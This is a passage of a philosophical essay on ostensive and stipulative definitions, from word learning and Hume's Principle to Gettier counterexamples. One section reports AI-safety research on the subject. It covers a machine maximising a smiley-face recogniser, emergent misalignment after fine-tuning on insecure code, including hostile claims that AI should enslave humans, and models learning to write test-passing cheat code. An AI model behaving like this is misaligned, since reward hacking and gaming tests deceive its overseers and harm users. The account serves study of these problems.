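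These results have two limitations. The categories were familiar, so some children could have translated "fep" into a word they already knew. Xu and Tenenbaum think this unlikely, because an earlier study found that only about half of four-year-olds knew "animal", and some of the groups, such as yellow trucks, have no name of their own. The experiments also tested only which things the children applied the words to, and a child might sort all the toys correctly without knowing that animals breathe and grow.

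The assumption about the teacher also matters. Seeing three Dalmatians is a coincidence only if other dogs could have turned up, which they couldn't at a kennel that keeps only Dalmatians. People seem to take this into account. Lewis and Frank (2018) report in *Still Suspicious* that in earlier experiments learners narrowed the meaning only when an informative teacher had chosen the examples.

### A dispute over the suspicious coincidence

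*Learning Words in Space and Time* (Spencer, Perone and colleagues, 2011) proposes an explanation of the Dalmatian effect that doesn't require learners to reason about what else the teacher could have shown. When learners see three Dalmatians side by side, they compare them, notice and remember what they share, including spots, and afterwards accept only things with spots. If this is right, the effect should disappear when people see the examples separately, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

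Spencer and colleagues repeated the experiment with each picture visible for one second at a time. The effect disappeared and even seemed to reverse, with people generalising slightly more widely from three Dalmatians than from one. When the pictures appeared together, the original result came back.

Lewis and Frank suspected something else was responsible, because the two teams' procedures differed in several small ways. They ran 12 experiments with 50 people each and varied four things: whether the pictures appeared together or in sequence, whether the trials with one example came before or after the trials with three, whether the trials were grouped by type, and whether the new words stayed the same. They reproduced both teams' results. But when they analysed their experiments together with the earlier ones, only the order of the one-example and three-example trials reliably predicted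 the size of the effect. When the single Dalmatian came first, the effect was large even for pictures shown one at a time (between 1.2 and 1.4 standard deviations). When it came after the three examples, the effect was close to zero or slightly negative.

Lewis and Frank's explanation is that people who had already seen three Dalmatians treated the next one as a fourth, and so interpreted the new word narrowly too. That would make sense if the trials were part of one conversation. But they acknowledge a weakness in this explanation. In some experiments the single Dalmatian had a different name from the earlier three, so people should have realized it was an example of something else, yet the order mattered just as much. They suggest that people paid little attention to the names. They also have only a speculative explanation for why showing the pictures in sequence reversed the effect instead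 of eliminating it.

The evidence counts more against Spencer and colleagues' explanation, which predicts that timing should matter whichever trials come first. Xu and Tenenbaum's original model didn't predict the influence of order either, and can account for it only with added assumptions about how people interpret an experimenter. Those assumptions make the theory harder to refute, but they fit the experiments with buckets and trays, which found that children treat an example as something a person has chosen to show them.

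### Smiling faces

Engineers also teach machines by example. They give a program a set of labelled cases and adjust it until its labels match the ones given. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the safety of highly intelligent machines, argued over whether a program trained this way has learned the concept the engineers had in mind.

In *Super-intelligent machines* (2001), Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky asked whether the recogniser would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If it did, a sufficiently powerful machine could obtain its reward most easily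 by covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

Hibbard thought this absurd. In his *Reply to AIRisk* he accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than truth and of confusing reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, with one kind of neural network. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions that was more accurate than any person and would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy human.

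In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied with an old story about the US Army, though he had never been able to trace the story's source. Researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of trees with tanks and 50 of trees without. It then classified another 100 photographs correctly. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

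The story may well be a legend, but it illustrates a real problem. In the researchers' photographs, "contains a tank" and "taken on a cloudy day" applied to exactly the same pictures. Xu and Tenenbaum's rule could not have separated them, because two meanings that cover the same things have the same size. More photographs from the same two days would not have helped. The researchers took the intended category for granted because they were thinking about tanks. What the network learned depended only on the pictures and on which patterns were easier for it to learn.

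Yudkowsky calls a category "magical" when it seems simple to us only because our own minds do the sorting. "Happy" seems to name one thing, but a person who applies it to unfamiliar cases draws on a great deal that nobody has written down or put into a training set. The network in the story responded to the weather. In Yudkowsky's view, this was a mistake only in comparison with what the researchers wanted, because the network had no further standard that would make its answer an error.

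Hibbard has a reasonable point about accuracy. Engineers who foresee the smiley faces can put them into the training set with the right label, and a current language model can easily explain that a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person. But people can only check a recogniser on cases they have. A machine at an early stage cannot yet make molecular smiley faces, so nobody will have corrected it about them. A powerful machine that searches for the easiest way to satisfy the recogniser will also tend to find the cases that nobody checked. Hibbard's separation of a machine's motives from its means makes this problem harder to avoid, because a machine may understand perfectly well what people meant by "happy" and still pursue whatever the hard-wired recogniser rewards.

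### Distinctions and definitions

Stuart Armstrong contrasts sorting the cases one has met with grasping the concept behind them in *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, a post dated 14 March 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He calls a test that separates members from non-members in a particular environment a "distinction". An ostensive definition starts from examples and extends to a natural category in whatever environment the learner enters next.

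Armstrong imagines a child who has seen no dogs except small black ones, and nothing else that is small and black. "Is it small and black?" is then a perfect test for dogs. Later the child encounters white poodles, Saint Bernards and small black rocks. The child can go back to the original dogs and ask which of the new things are of the same kind, which leads to the ordinary concept. Or the child can keep using the test, which lets in the rocks and excludes the poodles. The two procedures always gave the same answer in the first environment.

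In Armstrong's notation, *E* is the environment the learner knows and *E′* is a larger one that includes it. The examples extend to a natural category in *E*, and the distinction is the function that returns "true" for everything in that category and "false" for everything else in *E*. One can extend the examples to *E′* and then work out which distinction fits, or extend the old distinction to *E′* directly. Armstrong claims that the results may be very different, and that neural networks typically go wrong in unfamiliar conditions because they extend the old distinction when we wanted them to extend the examples.

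He sees the same error when a planner judges nail factories by the weight of what they produce. Weight distinguishes productive factories from idle ones quite well until it becomes the target, and then managers make heavier nails. On this view, Plato's "featherless biped", which Diogenes countered with a plucked chicken, was also a distinction mistaken for a definition.

One of Armstrong's examples is less convincing. He argues that having a Y chromosome works as a way to distinguish males but is useless as a definition, because it would imply that nobody before the twentieth century had any idea what maleness was. Putnam would reject that inference, since on his account people in 1750 used "water" to refer to H₂O without being able to say that it was H₂O. Armstrong's stronger objection is that male birds have no Y chromosome, so the definition would classify them all as female.

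The weakest part of Armstrong's account is his assumption, in describing what the child ought to conclude, that the examples have one natural extension in the new environment. He admits that there could be several candidates, and he constructs a case in which the order of discovery affects the outcome. A child who goes straight from small black dogs to a world with every kind of animal may conclude that the word means dogs. A child who first spends time in a place with wolves and Saint Bernards may decide that the word covers both, and later settle on a category that includes both dogs and wolves. One reader found the general claim plausible but not the dog example. If two careful learners can reach different concepts from the same first examples, nobody can follow the advice to "extend the definition and not the distinction" without already having some idea of which categories are natural.

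Armstrong calls the general task concept extrapolation, and AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) illustrates it with a program that recognises hot dogs and is then shown an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. He suggests making the task easier by putting the examples in the context of other knowledge. Suppose a program has only two pictures of dogs, one standing and one lying down, seen from different sides. It has no direct evidence that dogs can change position. But if it has also seen videos of many other animals moving, and someone tells it that dogs are animals, it can work out that the two pictures may well show the same kind of thing, without needing many more pictures of dogs.

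### The same examples with a different description

Experiments on language models have found that a description can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

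The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. Its answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect.

Insecure code alone cannot explain this result. In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the assistant's insecure answers but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model trained on these examples also learned to write insecure code, but it showed no misalignment in the main tests.

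Like the two nuts, the 6,000 answers can be taken as examples of different things: writing insecure code, harming people who trust you, or giving users what they ask for. In the original set, the first two descriptions fit every case and the third fits none, because nobody asked for a flaw. In the classroom set, the added request rules out the second description, much as "This *number* is called 'two'" rules out taking "two" as a name for the group of nuts.

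That description is an interpretation that the experiment doesn't establish, and Betley and colleagues regarded a full explanation as an open problem. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network so that the example answers become more probable, but the procedure doesn't require the network to represent several possible lessons and choose between them. The comparison with a learner predicts that changing the description will change what the model does in new cases, but other accounts might predict the same thing.

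Two papers from later in 2025 turned the effect into a technique, which both call inoculation prompting. Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with an unwanted trait, adding an instruction to show that trait during training and removing the instruction before testing. In their simplest case, every example answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction that it always speaks Spanish learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when tested. Similarly, an instruction to behave maliciously reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

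The Spanish case resembles Kotarbińska's turquoise mug. Two features always occurred together in the examples, so the examples could not show which one the trainers wanted, and a sentence ruled one of them out. Nevin Wichers and colleagues applied the method to programming tasks in which a model can learn to cheat by writing code that passes the supplied tests but fails on anything else. They explicitly asked for such code during training, and the models were then less likely to produce it unasked.

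Tan and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't mention concepts. If an instruction already makes Spanish answers likely, the Spanish in the examples is unsurprising, so there is less pressure on the model's general behaviour to change during training. Surprise also matters in Xu and Tenenbaum's account, where learners drew a strong conclusion from three Dalmatians only because another meaning made those examples unlikely. But their Bayesian model describes how probable each meaning should be given the evidence, while Tan and colleagues describe how much training alters a network. A model could also pass the test by learning a conditional habit, "answer in Spanish when told to", without inferring what the examples had in common. To find out which happened, one would have to test the model with instructions that resemble the training instruction without repeating it, much as Wittgenstein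 would watch how a learner goes on to use the word.

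## What can a stipulated definition prove?

Someone who learns a word from examples has to work out what the examples have in common, whereas a stipulation states the condition outright. If an astronomer stipulates that "glim" means a planet that supports life, anyone can infer that every glim supports life without observing any planets. Philosophers have hoped to prove much more from definitions, including the truths of arithmetic and the existence of God. Logicians use two tests to check whether a stipulation does more than give a word a meaning.

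### Eliminability and conservativeness

A definition passes the test of eliminability if people can restate anything they say with the new word without using it, perhaps at greater length. It passes the test of conservativeness if it doesn't let anyone prove a claim that doesn't use the word and that they couldn't prove before.

To make this exact, logicians compare a language *L*, which has its own axioms and rules of proof, with the language *L*⁺ that results from adding the new word and its definition. A formula is a sentence, or something like a sentence with variables in it, such as "x is a planet". In the syntactic form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two criteria are roughly:

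Eliminability requires that every formula of *L*⁺ be provably equivalent, in *L*⁺, to some formula of *L*. Conservativeness requires that any formula of *L* that is provable in *L*⁺ was already provable in *L*.

Logicians often credit the criteria to the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski, but Gottlob Frege had already applied both in 1879.

The definition of "glim" is:

> x is a glim =df x is a planet and x supports life

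The sign "=df" means that either side can replace the other. Logic alone can therefore prove "every glim supports life", because it becomes "every planet that supports life supports life". But "there is a glim" becomes "there is a planet that supports life", which we know from living on Earth, not from logic. If the axioms of *L* already include the relevant facts about Earth, "there is a glim" is provable in *L*⁺, but its longer equivalent was already provable in *L*, so the definition only provides a shorter way to say it.

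Names need more care than general words. Suppose the astronomer now stipulates that "Vesper" is the name of the nearest glim outside the solar system. In classical logic every name stands for something, so it follows that some planet outside the solar system supports life. That conclusion contains neither "glim" nor "Vesper", and no astronomer has established it. If two glims tied for nearest, each would be Vesper, so they would have to be the same planet. The astronomer must therefore prove that exactly one thing fits the description before introducing the name.

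The same condition explains why we can't divide by zero. Suppose a mathematician defines *y*/*x* as the number *z* for which *y* = *x* × *z*. Then 0/0 is 1, because 0 = 0 × 1, and 0/0 is also 2, because 0 = 0 × 2, so 1 = 2. Mathematicians can avoid this by treating "0/0" as meaningless or by stipulating that anything divided by zero is 0. The second policy is consistent but has odd results, such as 5/0 = 3/0, which reflect only the mathematician's choice about how to treat division by zero.

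A definition that fails eliminability may not lead to false conclusions, but it leaves the word's meaning unclear. Hale and Wright (2000), in *Implicit Definition and the A Priori*, consider someone who tries to define a new predicate *f* by stipulating "If the Moon exists, then it is *f*". This is presumably conservative, but *f* could mean "orbits the Earth", "is roughly spherical" or "consists mostly of rock", so nobody could work out what it would take for Saturn or a cricket ball to be *f*. If the speaker instead stipulates "The Moon is *f*", the definition also fails conservativeness, because it implies that the Moon exists.

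### Tonk

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a word that shows how badly a stipulation can go wrong. His target was the view that rules of inference give logical words their whole meaning. On this view, someone knows what "and" means if they know that they may infer "A and B" from A together with B, and may infer either A or B from "A and B". Prior replied that if rules are enough, anyone can create a meaningful word by making up rules for it. He proposed "tonk", with two rules:

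- From A, one may infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", one may infer B.

The first rule resembles one for "or", and the second resembles one for "and". Together they allow this argument:

1. Snow is white.
2. Snow is white tonk Paris is in Peru. (From 1, by the first rule.)
3. Paris is in Peru. (From 2, by the second rule.)

Any other sentence could replace "Paris is in Peru", so anyone who accepts tonk can derive any sentence from any other. Prior took this to show that a word must have a meaning before anyone can tell which rules are right for it.

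Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that rules can define a logical word, but that people already have a practice of reasoning with sentences that do not contain the word, which settles what follows from what among those sentences. New rules must not change this, a requirement called conservativeness. "Snow is white, so Paris is in Peru" was a bad argument before anyone introduced tonk, and the rules for tonk would make it a good one. The rules for "and" meet the requirement because a reasoner needs both A and B to infer "A and B", and can use the rules to infer only those two sentences from it. Belnap also required uniqueness, meaning that two words with the same defining rules can't play different roles in inference.

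Belnap's reply explains what is wrong with tonk without giving up the idea that rules can define a word. But whether a word passes his test depends on the reasoning people already accept. The argument about Paris chains two inferences, so it needs the principle that if B follows from A and C follows from B, then C follows from A. Belnap suspected that tonk might do less harm in a logic without this principle, and according to *How we learned to stop worrying and love tonk* (Estrada-González and Romero-Rodríguez, 2025), Roy Cook proved him right in 2005. But people chain inferences all the time in ordinary argument, so this result does little to make tonk usable there.

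Passing the test may not be enough to give a word a meaning. Hale and Wright describe a symbol, "%", for use in arithmetic. To assert "%: x has property A", a person must prove that an arbitrary number has A, just as they would for "every number has A". But from that assertion they may infer only that particular *even* numbers have A. These rules let nobody prove anything new, but it is hard to say what "%" means, because there is no reason to demand a proof about all numbers and then forbid conclusions about the odd ones. Hale and Wright therefore require a definition's rules to be in harmony, so that what one may infer from a statement matches the grounds for making it.

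### Anselm's definition of God

In the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury described God as that than which nothing greater can be thought, and argued that God must therefore exist. If "God" is a name introduced by this description, it is subject to the same condition as "Vesper". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* points out that the definition implies that God exists, but is legitimate only if exactly one being fits the description. Using the definition therefore requires first proving that exactly one being fits it, and that proof would already show that God exists. In logics that allow names that stand for nothing, the definition may well be legitimate, but it no longer implies that God exists.

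This refutes anyone who argues that God exists *by definition*. Anselm's defenders can fairly answer that he argued for the existence condition instead of assuming it. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

1. Even a person who denies that God exists understands the words "something than which nothing greater can be thought".
2. Whatever a person understands exists at least in the understanding.
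3. If this thing existed only in the understanding, one could think of it as existing in reality too, which would be greater.
4. One could then think of something greater than that than which nothing greater can be thought, which is a contradiction.
5. So it exists in reality as well.

These steps don't depend on the word "God", which could be added at the end. The rules for definitions therefore give no grounds for rejecting this version. The remaining questions are whether understanding a phrase puts a thing in the mind that can be compared with things outside it, and whether existing makes something greater. These are claims about minds and existence, so Anselm could not have made them true by stipulation.

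Descartes instead defended his argument by denying that he had made up a meaning for "God". He claimed to perceive a nature that did not depend on him, as a geometer perceives that the angles of a triangle must add up to two right angles. A description of that nature would be a real definition, so the freedom to stipulate is irrelevant. But the geometer's theorem holds even if there are no triangles, so Descartes had to argue that God's nature alone includes existence.

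In the 1970s Alvin Plantinga avoided the problem with names by defining a general term, like "glim", which needs no proof that anything fits it. He called a being "maximally great" if it is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect in every possible world, that is, in every way things could have been. He then added the premise that a maximally great being is possible. If one exists in some possible world, then by definition it exists in all of them, including ours.

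The definition is legitimate, but under it, granting that a maximally great being is possible concedes much more than it seems to. In the logic Plantinga used, someone who starts instead from the premise that there might have been no maximally great being can prove that such a being is impossible. Plantinga accepted that his argument did not prove that God exists, and claimed only that it is reasonable to accept its premise. The disagreement is then about whether such a being is possible, which the definition can't settle.

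### Knowing the length of a stick without measuring it

"Every glim supports life" could not have been false, because replacing "glim" with its definition turns the sentence into a truth of logic. Saul Kripke argued that a stipulation can also give someone knowledge, without any observation, of a contingent truth (one that could have been false).

Suppose someone sets up the metric system by stipulating that "one metre" means the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. They seem to know, without measuring anything, that the stick is one metre long at that moment. But the stick could have been hotter then, and so slightly longer. On Kripke's view, "one metre" names a particular length, not whatever length the stick happens to have, so the hotter stick would have been more than one metre long. The person therefore seems to know a contingent truth *a priori* (without relying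 on observation). The same goes for a detective who uses "Jack the Ripper" to name whoever alone committed a series of murders. The detective knows that if one man committed them all, it was Jack the Ripper, although that man might have died in childhood and killed nobody.

Keith Donnellan replied in 1977 that such people gain knowledge of a fact about language. The person with the stick knows that the sentence "The stick is one metre long" is true because of how they introduced the word "metre". Someone who had never seen the stick could make the same stipulation and know that the sentence was true, without knowing whether the stick was as long as a finger or a street. Similarly, Hale and Wright observe that introducing the name brings the detective no nearer to knowing who the Ripper is.

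A defender of Kripke can answer that a person who understands a sentence and knows it is true also knows the fact it states. The dispute then depends on whether someone who has only a description understands "one metre" well enough. I find Donnellan's argument stronger when the person has never seen the stick.

Either way, the stipulation tells nobody how long the stick is in feet, or in any other unit that people already had.

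Someone who can see the stick also knows how long it looks, so their stipulation is partly an ostensive definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ostensive definitions can fail both criteria. When someone gives the name "Charlie" to the only insect they can see on a branch, their language may have had no other expression that distinguishes it from insects too small to see. In that case no sentence without the name is equivalent to "Charlie has six legs", and eliminability fails. The same is true of a natural-kind word introduced from a sample. Conservativeness can fail too, because "there is an insect on the branch" follows from the naming, and the speaker may have had no way to prove it before. This is not a defect in the definition, because the new information came from looking at the branch. If the speaker had only imagined the insect, the name would refer to nothing.

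### Quine on truth by convention

Rudolf Carnap and other philosophers of the early twentieth century hoped to explain all of logic and mathematics as true by convention. W. V. O. Quine argued in *Truth by Convention*, from the mid-1930s, that this cannot work for logic. There are infinitely many logical truths, so people can't adopt them one at a time and need general conventions, such as "every sentence of the form 'if p, then p' is true". To apply this to "if it rains, then it rains", someone must reason that all sentences of that form are true, that this is one of them, and that it is therefore true. That reasoning already uses logic, which the conventions were supposed to create. Fox (2010) argues in *Quine's Master Argument* that Quine's argument is a more general form of Prior's argument about tonk. Hale and Wright defend stipulation elsewhere, but they accept Quine's main point and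 agree that no stipulation can explain how people recognise that a conclusion follows when nobody has drawn it before.

In *Carnap and Logical Truth*, written in the 1950s, Quine granted that scientists sometimes make a sentence true by adopting it, but he argued that this is a fact about the sentence's history and not its lasting status. Suppose a physicist introduces a word for a substance by definition, and later research shows that the substance is also identical to something described in different terms. Physicists then use both identities as premises in the same way, and may give up either if the theory runs into trouble. Their current use of the two sentences doesn't show which one began as a stipulation.

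From 1889 to 1960 the metre was by definition the length of a platinum-iridium bar kept near Paris. In 1960 an international conference redefined it by the wavelength of light from krypton atoms. "This bar is one metre long" had been true by stipulation, but after the change someone could measure the bar and find the sentence slightly false, even though the bar itself had not changed.

A defender of stipulation can say that "metre" changed its meaning in 1960, so the old sentence and the new one have the same wording but different meanings. This is plausible because a conference voted on the change. When scientists revise a theory without voting on its vocabulary, it is much harder to tell whether they changed the meaning of a word or their beliefs about the world.

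Hale and Wright suggest a way to separate a theory's stipulations from its empirical claims. Instead of stipulating a whole theory of electrons, physicists could stipulate only that *if* anything behaves as the theory describes, electrons do. If experiments showed that nothing behaves that way, they would refute the theory but not the stipulation. The suggestion answers the worry that evidence could overturn a definition. But it doesn't show that physicists have divided their theories this way, and Quine's point was about how they treat the sentences they use.

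### Arrogant definitions

The stipulation about electrons is an implicit definition. It requires a sentence containing "electron" to be true, rather than giving a phrase that can replace the word. Hale and Wright call such a stipulation "arrogant" if nobody could justifiably affirm the sentence without further investigation. "Jack the Ripper is the perpetrator of this series of killings" is arrogant, because several people or a bizarre run of accidents might have caused the deaths. They don't consider it arrogant to stipulate "If anyone singly perpetrated all these killings, it was Jack the Ripper". The definition of "glim" would also become arrogant if the astronomer added that there is at least one. Hale and Wright generally advise stipulating conditionals, which state what would have to be the case for the new word to apply, without asserting that it is the case.

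Hale and Wright's main interest is arithmetic. They consider it arrogant to define "number" by simply laying down the usual axioms, because those axioms require infinitely many objects. They prefer a sentence known as Hume's Principle:

> The number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs can be paired off one to one.

A waiter who puts one fork beside every knife knows, without counting, that there are as many forks as knives. The principle is similar. Things of two kinds are equal in number exactly when they can be paired off one to one. This looks modest, but a great deal follows from it. Nothing fails to be identical to itself, so the things that are not self-identical trivially pair off with themselves. By the principle, the number of them is the same as itself, so that number exists, and it is 0. The number of things identical to 0 is then 1, the number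 of things identical to 0 or 1 is 2, and so on without end. With a sufficiently strong logic, the usual axioms of arithmetic follow.

Hume's Principle fails both of the original criteria. It lets people prove, for any *n*, that there are at least *n* objects, which can be stated without the word "number". Hale and Wright relax conservativeness so that a definition may have consequences about the things it introduces, but must not add commitments about things people already recognised. They also insist that they are stipulating only the conditions under which statements about numbers are true, not that numbers exist. Logic then shows that some of those conditions hold.

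Hartry Field objects that we are entitled to claim only that *if* numbers exist, Hume's Principle holds. Pairing forks with knives seems to involve only cutlery, and he sees no reason why it should guarantee that a number exists. Hale and Wright answer that the principle states what numbers are, so someone who accepts it already treats the pairing as enough for a number to exist. Their answer is coherent, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that a stipulation can make it enough.

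George Boolos raised a more damaging problem in 1990, when he found another principle of the same form that is consistent by itself but contradicts Hume's Principle. If the right form were enough to make a principle true by stipulation, both would be true, which is impossible. Wright tried to exclude the unwanted principles with the relaxed version of conservativeness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Weir revived the problem against this proposal in 2003. Some later defenders have therefore returned to stricter requirements. Øystein Linnebo, for example, accepts only principles that satisfy both original criteria in suitable contexts.

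## When a definition and the standard examples conflict, which should give way?

A pure stipulation can't conflict with examples, because the speaker decides what the new word applies to. If the astronomer's definition of "glim" excludes Mars, then Mars is not a glim. But many definitions are meant to capture the meaning of a word that people already use and have firm opinions about how to apply. When the definition and those opinions disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and philosophers since Plato have argued about which to give up.

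### Socrates and Euthyphro

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates is about to stand trial for impiety when he meets Euthyphro outside the court. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder. A labourer on the family's farm on Naxos had killed a servant, so Euthyphro's father tied the labourer up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens to ask a diviner what to do with him. The labourer died of cold and hunger before the messenger came back. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious to prosecute one's father, but Euthyphro claims to know exactly what piety is, so Socrates asks him to explain it.

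Euthyphro answers that piety is doing what he is doing now. Socrates objects that many other acts are pious too, and that he didn't ask for "two or three examples of piety". He wants the one idea that makes all pious acts pious, so that he can use it as a standard for judging any action. He wants a standard because, as he says a little later, people who disagree about a number can do the sum, and people who disagree about a weight can use scales, but nothing similar settles a quarrel about what is just or good.

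Euthyphro then proposes that piety is what is dear to the gods. But he believes the gods quarrel, so the same act may please Zeus and anger Cronos. Socrates amends the definition to "what all the gods love", and Euthyphro accepts. Socrates then asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro thinks the gods love them because they are pious, so the gods' love can't be what makes them pious. The definition might cover exactly the right acts, so that no example could refute it, and still not be the standard Socrates asked for.

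### Geach's charge

In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a fallacy. As Wolfsdorf (2004) explains in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, Geach thought Socrates assumed that nobody knows they are applying a word correctly unless they can give a general criterion for it, and that collecting examples doesn't help in finding out what the word means. Geach replied that we "know heaps of things" without being able to define our terms. People who agree on the examples can look for a criterion that fits them, and people who agree on a criterion can use it to check the examples. People who agree on neither can do neither, and can't even tell whether they mean the same thing by the word.

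Some scholars deny that Socrates made the first assumption. In the *Laches*, he accepts that soldiers who hold their place in the ranks are courageous, lists several other kinds of courageous people, and asks what they all have in common. On this reading, he requires a definition only for hard cases, such as Euthyphro's prosecution of his father. Wolfsdorf thinks the reading fails for other dialogues. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates describes a man, really himself, who rebuked him for praising parts of speeches as beautiful when he couldn't say what the beautiful is. The man asks how Socrates will know whether anyone has spoken, or done anything else, beautifully. Nothing in the story suggests that the speeches were hard to judge.

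William Prior (not the Prior who invented "tonk") accepts that Plato held the first assumption, but argues in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998) that it is not a fallacy. According to Wolfsdorf, Prior argues that Plato counts something as knowledge only if the person can explain it. Someone who can't define courage may therefore believe that a soldier is courageous without knowing it, and an inquiry can begin from such beliefs. A person who sorts things into classes starts with alleged examples and needs to be only reasonably confident that some are genuine. After finding a criterion, they discard the others.

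This means Socrates doesn't contradict himself, but Wolfsdorf thinks a version of Geach's worry remains. A scientist's sample can include a few false examples, but most of them have to be genuine. Wolfsdorf counts 25 proposed definitions in six of Plato's early dialogues, and Socrates collects examples and asks what they share only once, in the discussion of courage. More often he tests a definition against a general condition, such as that courage is always beautiful. His companions usually accept these conditions and he rarely defends them, so a definition could satisfy all of them and still be false.

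Socrates had a good reason to refuse Euthyphro's example, because Euthyphro and his relatives disagreed about whether prosecuting his father was pious. That reason doesn't apply to examples that nobody disputes.

### A chicken and ten coins

The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius tells a story in which Plato wins applause for defining a human being as a featherless biped. Diogenes the Cynic plucks a chicken, carries it into Plato's school and announces, "Here is Plato's human." Plato's followers then add "with broad nails" to the definition.

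One plucked chicken was enough to refute the definition of a human as a featherless thing with two legs, because everyone was more certain that the chicken wasn't human than that the definition was right. But the counterexample didn't show what makes something human, and the amended definition excludes chickens without explaining this any better.

Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper contains the best-known modern counterexample to a definition. He argued against the view that a person knows something exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too happens to have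 ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it seems wrong to say that he knew it.

The definition was supposed to hold in every possible situation, so even an imaginary case like Smith's refutes it if the case is possible. The argument needs only the premise that someone in Smith's position would have a justified true belief without knowledge.

Even that premise needs care, because a short story leaves out most of the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on intuition describes the worry that Smith would have knowledge on some ways of filling in Gettier's story. Suppose the company hands ten coins to every applicant and Smith has seen it do so. He would then know that whoever gets the job has ten coins. Gettier didn't intend this, and he could have added a sentence to exclude it. But his counterexample relies on readers to fill in the ordinary details,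 much as someone who points relies on the learner to ignore the dust on the crayon.

Most philosophers of knowledge gave up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Colin McGinn's *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?* still defends it as a good theory, because it connects knowledge with truth and justification and is adequate for most practical purposes. McGinn grants that the three conditions are not logically sufficient, so he disagrees with Gettier less about whether Smith has knowledge than about how much a theory of knowledge has to accomplish.

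### When a theory may overrule a case

A more radical response is to keep the definition and say that Smith did know. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that this could be right, although he thinks it is perhaps unlikely.

Weatherson points out that philosophers treat counterexamples differently in ethics than in the study of knowledge. Utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever one produces the most welfare, which implies that punishing an innocent person would be right if it did enough good. Most people find that wrong, and philosophers count it against utilitarianism, but few treat it as an immediate refutation. Yet philosophers of knowledge have abandoned dozens of definitions, each because of a single case. Weatherson thinks the philosophers of knowledge are usually the ones making the mistake, because a strong impression about a case can be wrong.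 For thousands of years slavery seemed acceptable to many people, and in experiments people have judged that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is by itself.

He proposes judging a theory by four tests:

- It should agree with most of our judgements about cases, especially the firmest ones.
- It should not have general consequences that we can't accept.
- It should analyse a theoretically important concept in terms that are themselves theoretically important.
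- It should be simple.

Defining knowledge by saying "A person knows every truth, provided that the person exists" is simple, but the definition fails because it conflicts with so many of our judgements. The traditional definition of knowledge conflicts with far fewer, so it might still do best overall if its rivals are complicated and arbitrary.

A counterexample is also weaker evidence against a definition when someone can explain why it misleads us. Gilbert Ryle thought that an innocent act such as scratching one's head was neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice's work suggests that Ryle was misled because people don't bother to call an act voluntary unless something about it is suspect. Calling the scratch voluntary would be odd but still true.

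Weatherson argues that people could start saying "Smith knew" without changing the meaning of "know". He relies on a theory of meaning from David Lewis, on which a word stands for the property that best combines two features: it fits most of what speakers say, and it is natural, meaning that it groups together things that really are alike. Natural properties are scarce, so only one may roughly fit our use of "know". If so, we can misapply the word to a whole class of cases and still be talking about that property, just as people who called whales fish were still talking about fish.

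The theory has to be compatible with the fact that some odd remarks do show that the speaker means something different by a word. Weatherson borrows an example from Robert Cummins about a child who says "It isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys", which would make us suspect the child's politics. If the child said "It is fair that dreams are purple", we would suspect that the child meant something else by "fair".

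Peter Klein gave Weatherson a better argument against the traditional definition. In ordinary cases, a justified belief is true for reasons connected with its justification, but in Gettier's cases it is true by luck. Klein suggested that the definition therefore groups together two different things, as "jade" covers two minerals. If so, the definition doesn't pick out a natural property and loses the advantage that was supposed to outweigh the counterexamples. Weatherson finds this compelling at first sight. Klein's use of the example is more informative than a report that Smith seems not to know, because it identifies a difference between Smith and someone who does know that would exist whatever we called it.

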